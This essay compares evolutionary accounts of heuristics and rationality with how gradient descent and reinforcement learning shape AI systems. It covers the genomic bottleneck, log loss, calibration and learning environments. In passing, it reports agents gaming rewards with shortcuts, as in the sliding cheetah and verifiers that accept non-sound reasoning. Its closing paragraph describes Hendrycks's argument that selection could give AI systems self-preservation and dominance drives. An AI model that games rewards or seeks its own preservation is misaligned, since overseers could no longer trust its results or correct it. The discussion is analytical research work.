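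Otworowska and colleagues do not reject the toolbox theory, and suggest that learning, alone or combined with evolution, might produce good toolboxes, because a learner can model its environment and use that model to guide the search. But such a learner would no longer be fast and frugal, so the theory would have to explain simple heuristics as the product of a complicated process.

### Is adaptation itself intractable?

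*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) makes a more general argument about the difficulty of this search. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the computation it needs grows so fast with its size that no method works in general beyond very small cases. Finding the action with the highest expected utility in any situation is intractable, which is a common objection to classical theories of rationality.

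Rich and colleagues consider three theories meant to avoid the problem: resource rationality, the toolbox theory, and massive modularity, which divides the whole mind into specialised parts that each use limited information. Each theory makes the mind's task easier but relies on evolution to provide the right strategies, heuristics or modules. Rich and colleagues formalise the problem evolution would have to solve and prove that it is intractable for all three theories.

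By contrast, they find that classical rationality is tractable to evolve, probably because one general procedure would work in every environment and evolution would not have to fit it to each. But an organism still couldn't carry out that procedure in a complicated world, whereas a toolbox is easy to use but hard for evolution to find.

The argument also applies to Bhui and colleagues' suggestion that evolution could end the regress of thinking about how much to think. If finding the best point to stop thinking is intractable, appealing to evolution only moves the problem to another process. Gigerenzer and colleagues had criticised resource rationality on the grounds that every added constraint makes optimisation harder, and a similar objection now applies to their own theory.

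However, a proof of intractability only rules out an efficient method that succeeds in every possible environment. Some environments may have regularities that make good heuristics easy to find. Species that failed to find them may also have died out, so the surviving species don't necessarily show that evolution finds good heuristics reliably. Rich and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with this. They acknowledge that scientists rarely know exactly how evolution proceeded, and argue that an appeal to evolution doesn't explain tractable thinking unless it also explains how evolution could find the required design.

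### Does an adaptive origin make a heuristic rational?

People might be irrational to use a heuristic even if evolution produced it. Rich writes in *New Philosophical Underpinnings for Ecological Rationality* that the developers of ecological rationality claim it describes both how people think and how they should think. Boudry and colleagues argue that some defences of human rationality move illegitimately between the two. They call this a locus shift because it treats the good design of a heuristic as good reasoning by the person who uses it.

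Boudry and colleagues hold that a person reasons rationally only with some understanding of the goal and of why the method should achieve it. A fielder who unknowingly uses the gaze heuristic deserves no more credit for its design than people deserve for the design of their immune systems, though using it is not irrational either. Boudry and colleagues accept that people are being rational when they can explain why recognising a city's name suggests that it is large, and stop relying on recognition when they have a reason to distrust it.

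Boudry and colleagues use the gambler's fallacy to show why they think the distinction matters. Some roulette players believe that a number is more likely to come up if it has not done so for a while. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this is rarely a fallacy outside casinos, because many natural events do become more likely the longer they have not happened. After a week of rain, for example, a dry day may be more likely. Boudry and colleagues reply that the belief is still a fallacy in a casino. An experienced player knows, or can easily learn, that past spins do not affect the next one, and many players feel the intuition but do not act on it.

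A heuristic that evolution favoured may serve a person badly for two reasons. The environment may have changed, as with a taste for sugar that was useful when food was scarce. Selection also favours the spread of genes, not the interests of the individual. A bee that dies when it stings may help its relatives to survive, but it doesn't benefit itself. Probability matching has the same problem. It can help a lineage to survive shared disasters, but when draws are independent, someone who bets on a 75% favourite 75% of the time will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always bets on it.

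This argument depends partly on a demanding definition of rationality, which requires the user of a method to understand it. A looser definition might count any reliable method as rational. But even on that definition, a method would not be rational just because natural selection produced it. Selection favors methods that help organisms reproduce, which are not always the accurate ones, as in the example of the predator. A method that was reliable for our ancestors also may not be reliable now.

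Boudry and colleagues accept defences that do not appeal to evolution. In the Linda problem, people may reasonably take "probable" to mean "plausible", since otherwise the description of Linda would be irrelevant. Doctors who ignore how common a disease is may be allowing for the fact that their patients are not a random sample, since people usually see a doctor when they have symptoms. In one set of experiments, people took base rates into account when they drew the cases blindly from an urn and so could see that the sample was random. Psychologists still disagree about how far such changes remove the errors. If the errors do disappear, the explanation is that people had sensibly answered a different question, and that explanation would work equally well if they had learned to reason that way at school.

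## How far does the evolutionary evidence carry over to trained AI systems?

Natural selection and gradient training both keep whatever scores well, but they work under different limits and often towards different objectives, so each evolutionary result has to be checked separately before it is applied to trained AI systems. Training also differs from evolution in how much it has to supply. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, suggests that "supervised learning" in networks might as accurately be called "supervised evolution". An animal gets most of its useful information from its genes and only a little from its own experience, whereas a network usually starts with random weights and has to learn everything from its training data. Training therefore fills the roles of both evolution and learning.

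### The cost of thinking

An animal that stops to think loses time it could spend feeding, and a larger brain needs more food. That is why individuals in the earlier example from Lo and Zhang's model did best by collecting only three signals.

A transformer performs the same number of operations in a forward pass whether it uses one of five such signals in its input or all five. The majority of five is right 94.2% of the time and the majority of three 89.6%, so a reward for accuracy favours using all five. If the model has to write tokens to consult each signal and is penalised for length, using three becomes better than using five once the penalty exceeds 0.023 points per signal, where a correct answer earns one point. The evolutionary argument for gathering little evidence therefore applies to written reasoning under a length penalty, but not to a single forward pass.

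A reasoning method can still use up capacity that other calculations in the same forward pass need. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of a network limited to 50 successive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A crude rule has an advantage only if the network uses the saved capacity to do something else better.

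"Cheap" can also mean something different for a network. In the discussion of the essay, its author argues that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and favours small weights. The general circuit for modular addition has small weights, even if it takes as many operations as memorising the answers. Training can also select a rule just because gradient descent learns it sooner.

Lo and Zhang's other reason for a short memory is that the environment drifts. This reason doesn't depend on how much effort thinking takes, and it applies to networks too, because the best forecast for drifting data gives more weight to recent observations.

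### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution can change a brain's wiring only by changing the genome, which in large animals is far too small to list every connection. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, which store two bits each. The human brain has about 10^14 connections, and specifying the target of each takes about 37 bits.

| | Capacity of the genome (bits) | Needed to list the connections (bits) |
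|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a small worm | 2 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^4 |
| Human | 6 × 10^9 | 3.7 × 10^15 |

The worm's genome could easily store its wiring as a table. The human genome is too small for this by a factor of about 600,000, so it has to contain rules for growing the connections. Zador suggests that this limit favours generic rules, which are more likely to work on new problems. He points out that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

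Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. A network this large can store many special rules as well as general ones, so the pressure toward general rules is weaker than it is for a genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested what happens when a network does have a bottleneck. Their "genome" is a small network that receives binary labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons generates a much larger network. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a short time, fitted the genome to its new weights, and used the genome to generate the starting weights for the next round. Their aim was to minimise

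error before further training + γ × size of the genome.

This has the same form as Binz and colleagues' objective, but the penalty applies to the instructions for producing the weights.

A genome of 1,973 parameters generated a network of 636,010 parameters that recognised 94% of new handwritten digits without further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered as well as their range of values.

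The evidence that compression produces more general rules is mixed. Networks generated by the digit genome learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than networks with random weights. In another experiment, the researchers took a nine-layer network trained on photographs, compressed it 92-fold, and trained the generated network on house numbers. The generated network learned as quickly as one that started with the original weights. When they transferred only the first two layers, the compressed version learned faster than the original. Transferring only the last two compressed layers was worse than starting from random weights, presumably because these layers contained features specific to the photographs.

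Compression also seemed to discourage shortcuts in a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forwards. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back. Networks generated from a genome about a fifth of their size made it run conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The learning curves come from just four training runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

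These results support the claim that a bottleneck can favour general rules, but they are not evidence that ordinary training does. Simplicity bias and weight decay also favour general rules, but they are usually soft limits, whereas a genome cannot exceed its capacity however much evidence there is. In the urn experiments, networks that had learned the general rule switched to memorising once the evidence outweighed the added complexity.

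### Blind variation and gradients

Natural selection acts on an individual's number of offspring, which combines the effects of all its inherited traits, so a harmful mutation can spread because the same individuals also carry a useful one. Gradient descent instead estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Testing GPT-3's weights one at a time would take 175 billion extra evaluations, but backpropagation, the standard method, calculates all the effects together with roughly the computation of a few forward passes.

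Each training step also builds on what the network has already learned, because it starts with the weights from the previous step. Animals pass on their genes, but not the skills they learned in life. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as relatively slow and inefficient, and attribute its success to huge numbers of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. They also optimized their genomes with gradients, so their results don't show that blind variation would have found the same genomes.

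Otworowska and colleagues' simulated populations rarely evolved good toolboxes of heuristics, but this is weak evidence about whether training can find good heuristics. The simulations searched by random mutation and recombination, whereas neural networks are trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent could not have searched those toolboxes at all, because replacing one yes/no question with another is a discrete change. But a neural network can represent similar rules with continuous weights, which gradient descent can adjust gradually.

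Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than pretraining is. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that never appears in the model's responses cannot be reinforced, just as selection cannot favour a mutation that never occurs. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information about a response of several thousand tokens, while pretraining provides a target for every token. The algorithm still calculates a separate change for each weight, but the reward doesn't indicate which tokens earned it. The difficulty of finding rare solutions therefore matters more for RLVR than for pretraining, although a pretrained model's responses are much better informed than random mutations.

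### Log loss as a growth rate

Suppose event A occurs 75% of the time, independently on each occasion. A network that gives A a probability of q has an expected log loss of

L(q) = −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q).

In the earlier population model, where a share q of individuals chooses A, the average growth in the logarithm of their numbers is

ln 2 + 0.75 ln q + 0.25 ln(1 − q) = ln 2 − L(q).

Any change in q that lowers the log loss therefore raises the growth rate by the same amount. The last column below shows how often a model would be right if it answered A with probability q.

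| q | Expected log loss | Growth factor per generation | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 1.14 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.655 | 1.04 | 0.700 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0 | 0.750 |

Log loss and long-run growth both favour a q of 0.75, while accuracy favours always choosing A.

The correspondence also holds for a mixture of rules. In the earlier mixed population, half the individuals chose A with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.5. After A occurs, the overall share choosing A rises from 0.625 to 0.65. A Bayesian predictor that began with equal confidence in the two rules would make the same forecasts. Bhui and colleagues describe a similar correspondence for finite populations, in which one standard model of evolution matches the particle filter, an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference by keeping a limited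 sample of hypotheses. They say the full implications of such links remain unclear.

This correspondence explains why models of evolution and of pretraining can both lead to Bayesian behaviour, but it doesn't make either model evidence for the other. Growth takes this form only under particular conditions, such as when a whole generation shares the same risk. Pretraining has this form because developers chose to use log loss, and the argument that log loss favours Bayesian forecasts doesn't depend on biology.

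### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time. Log loss rewards calibration, but a reward of 1 for each correct answer does not. In the example, the expected reward is 0.25 + 0.5q, which is highest at q = 1. A model trained on this reward alone should therefore always answer A, like a population whose members face independent risks.

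Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which weakens the effect. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the original odds of A by e^(0.5/β). With original odds of 3 to 1 and β = 0.25, the new odds are about 22 to 1, so the model answers A with probability 0.96. With β = 1, the probability is 0.83. Both probabilities are higher than the 0.75 that the evidence supports.

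OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. This change is in the expected direction, but it is only indirect evidence about RLVR because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning and GPT-4's post-training relied on human preferences. Vo and colleagues' work on Olmo-3-7B, described earlier, found that later training also made the model repeat the same choice more often when there was no right answer.

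A model that always answers A might still report that it is 75% sure when asked. A reward for correct answers does not directly train or penalise that report, so it could stay accurate or get worse. Developers can include the report in the reward, for example by giving a model that states a probability q for A a reward of 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if A occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If A occurs 75% of the time, the expected reward is higher for stating 0.75 (0.8125) than for stating certainty (0.75).

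### Kind and wicked feedback

A rule that succeeds in one environment may fail in another, as Houston and colleagues noted of animals in laboratories and as the cow and camel classifier showed. Neither selection nor training can favour a more general rule that scores no better on the cases encountered. This argument depends only on scores, so it applies equally to genes and weights. In the cheetah simulation, for example, running and sliding earned comparable rewards until the gravity changed.

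How much a rule should adapt depends on what changes and how quickly. Bhui and colleagues explain that a fixed trait works well if the environment stays the same over many generations, while changes within a lifetime call for learning and thinking. The urn experiments found a similar pattern in networks. Networks trained on only a few urns memorised them, while networks trained on more were more likely to use a general rule. The biology offers one way to interpret this result, but the evidence about networks comes from the experiments.

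Psychologists distinguish between kind and wicked learning environments. Bhui and colleagues describe a kind environment as one where feedback is complete, unbiased, unambiguous and prompt, and where the conditions for learning closely match the conditions in which the learning will be used. In a wicked environment, feedback may be incomplete, delayed, censored, confounded or irrelevant.

By these criteria, pretraining is a kind environment for learning to predict text. It scores every token immediately, and the model is likely to do well on similar text. The same data is a wicked environment for learning to answer questions correctly, because it shows what people wrote and not whether they were right. RLVR gives feedback on correctness, but only at the end of a response, and a verifier that accepts shortcuts can't distinguish sound reasoning from other ways of passing.

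In RLVR, the model also gets no feedback on responses it did not produce. Bhui and colleagues describe the hot stove effect, in which bad early experiences stop a learner from trying options that might have been rewarding. A length penalty could have this effect if it teaches a model to give up on hard problems before practice has improved its success rate. The effect can also occur in people and animals, so the evolutionary and psychological results are good reasons to look for it in RLVR, but only experiments on AI systems can show how often it happens there.

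### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Rich and colleagues' proof that adaptation is intractable has a counterpart for machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. In the claimed proof, an engineer can use any learning method and draw perfect data from a distribution of situations and human responses. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit, that gives a suitable response more often than chance. The margin over chance may be small and the method may fail most of the time, but neither the margin nor the method's probability of success can shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

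The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine which of two cases holds, given samples of inputs and yes/no outputs from a distribution. Either a short, efficient program predicts every output, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and one of these is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that telling the two cases apart is intractable. The argument has three steps.

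1. Suppose an efficient learning method exists. Run it several times on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Test the resulting programs on new samples and keep the best one.
3. If it does noticeably better than chance, the first case holds. If not, the second case almost certainly holds.

The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that current AI systems are "decoys" that must differ substantially from people, even if they seem human-like in casual tests.

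*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because it changes what the data can be. The claim is about human behaviour, which is highly structured, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently, including outputs scrambled by a cryptographic function. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on those outputs. The same reasoning would "prove" that networks cannot learn to distinguish dark images from bright ones, which is easy.

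This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy considers a repair: people can carry out algorithms, and the outputs of some algorithms might be unlearnable. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning the outputs may become easier if the training data includes the intermediate steps. A successful proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely, and it would probably have to allow for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network better suited to some data than to others. For example, convolutional networks suit natural images.

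Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like cognition is learnable. The success of current language models doesn't prove it either, because intractability concerns how the difficulty of learning grows as situations become more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Rich and colleagues' proof about evolution has a similar limitation. Neither result shows which reasoning strategies training will select.

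### Which evolutionary results apply to training?

Some of the other evolutionary results describe the best behaviour for a given reward, so they apply to any system that maximises that reward. In the predator example, ignoring a real predator was 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the best rule was to run when the probability of a predator was above about 5%. A model that inspects machine parts should use the same threshold for flagging faults if missing a fault is penalised 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Training on log loss would not bias the model towards reporting faults, because the best forecast for a 5% chance of a fault is 5%. A model that maximises total reward may also make choices that look circular, as the foraging animal did, if each choice affects which options come next.

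| Evolutionary result | What it tells us about training |
|---|---|
| Rules that score equally well can differ in new conditions | Evidence, because the argument depends only on scores |
| Unequal harms justify biased decisions | Evidence for reinforcement learning with similar rewards |
| Costly signals favour using little evidence | Evidence where developers penalise tokens |
| A shared risk favours matching probabilities | Analogy to log loss, misleading for rewards based on correct answers |
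| A small genome favours general rules | Analogy to simplicity bias, misleading if treated as a fixed limit on networks |
| Blind search rarely finds good toolboxes | Misleading for pretraining, a partial analogy for reinforcement learning |
| Adaptation is intractable in general | Misleading if taken to show that training must fail on structured data |

Selection can also act on finished AI systems, as developers and users keep some and abandon others. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. That selection would favour whatever kept a system in use. Gradient descent does not reward a network for surviving or being copied unless the training task does, so evidence about competition between finished systems would not show which reasoning strategies training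 selects.
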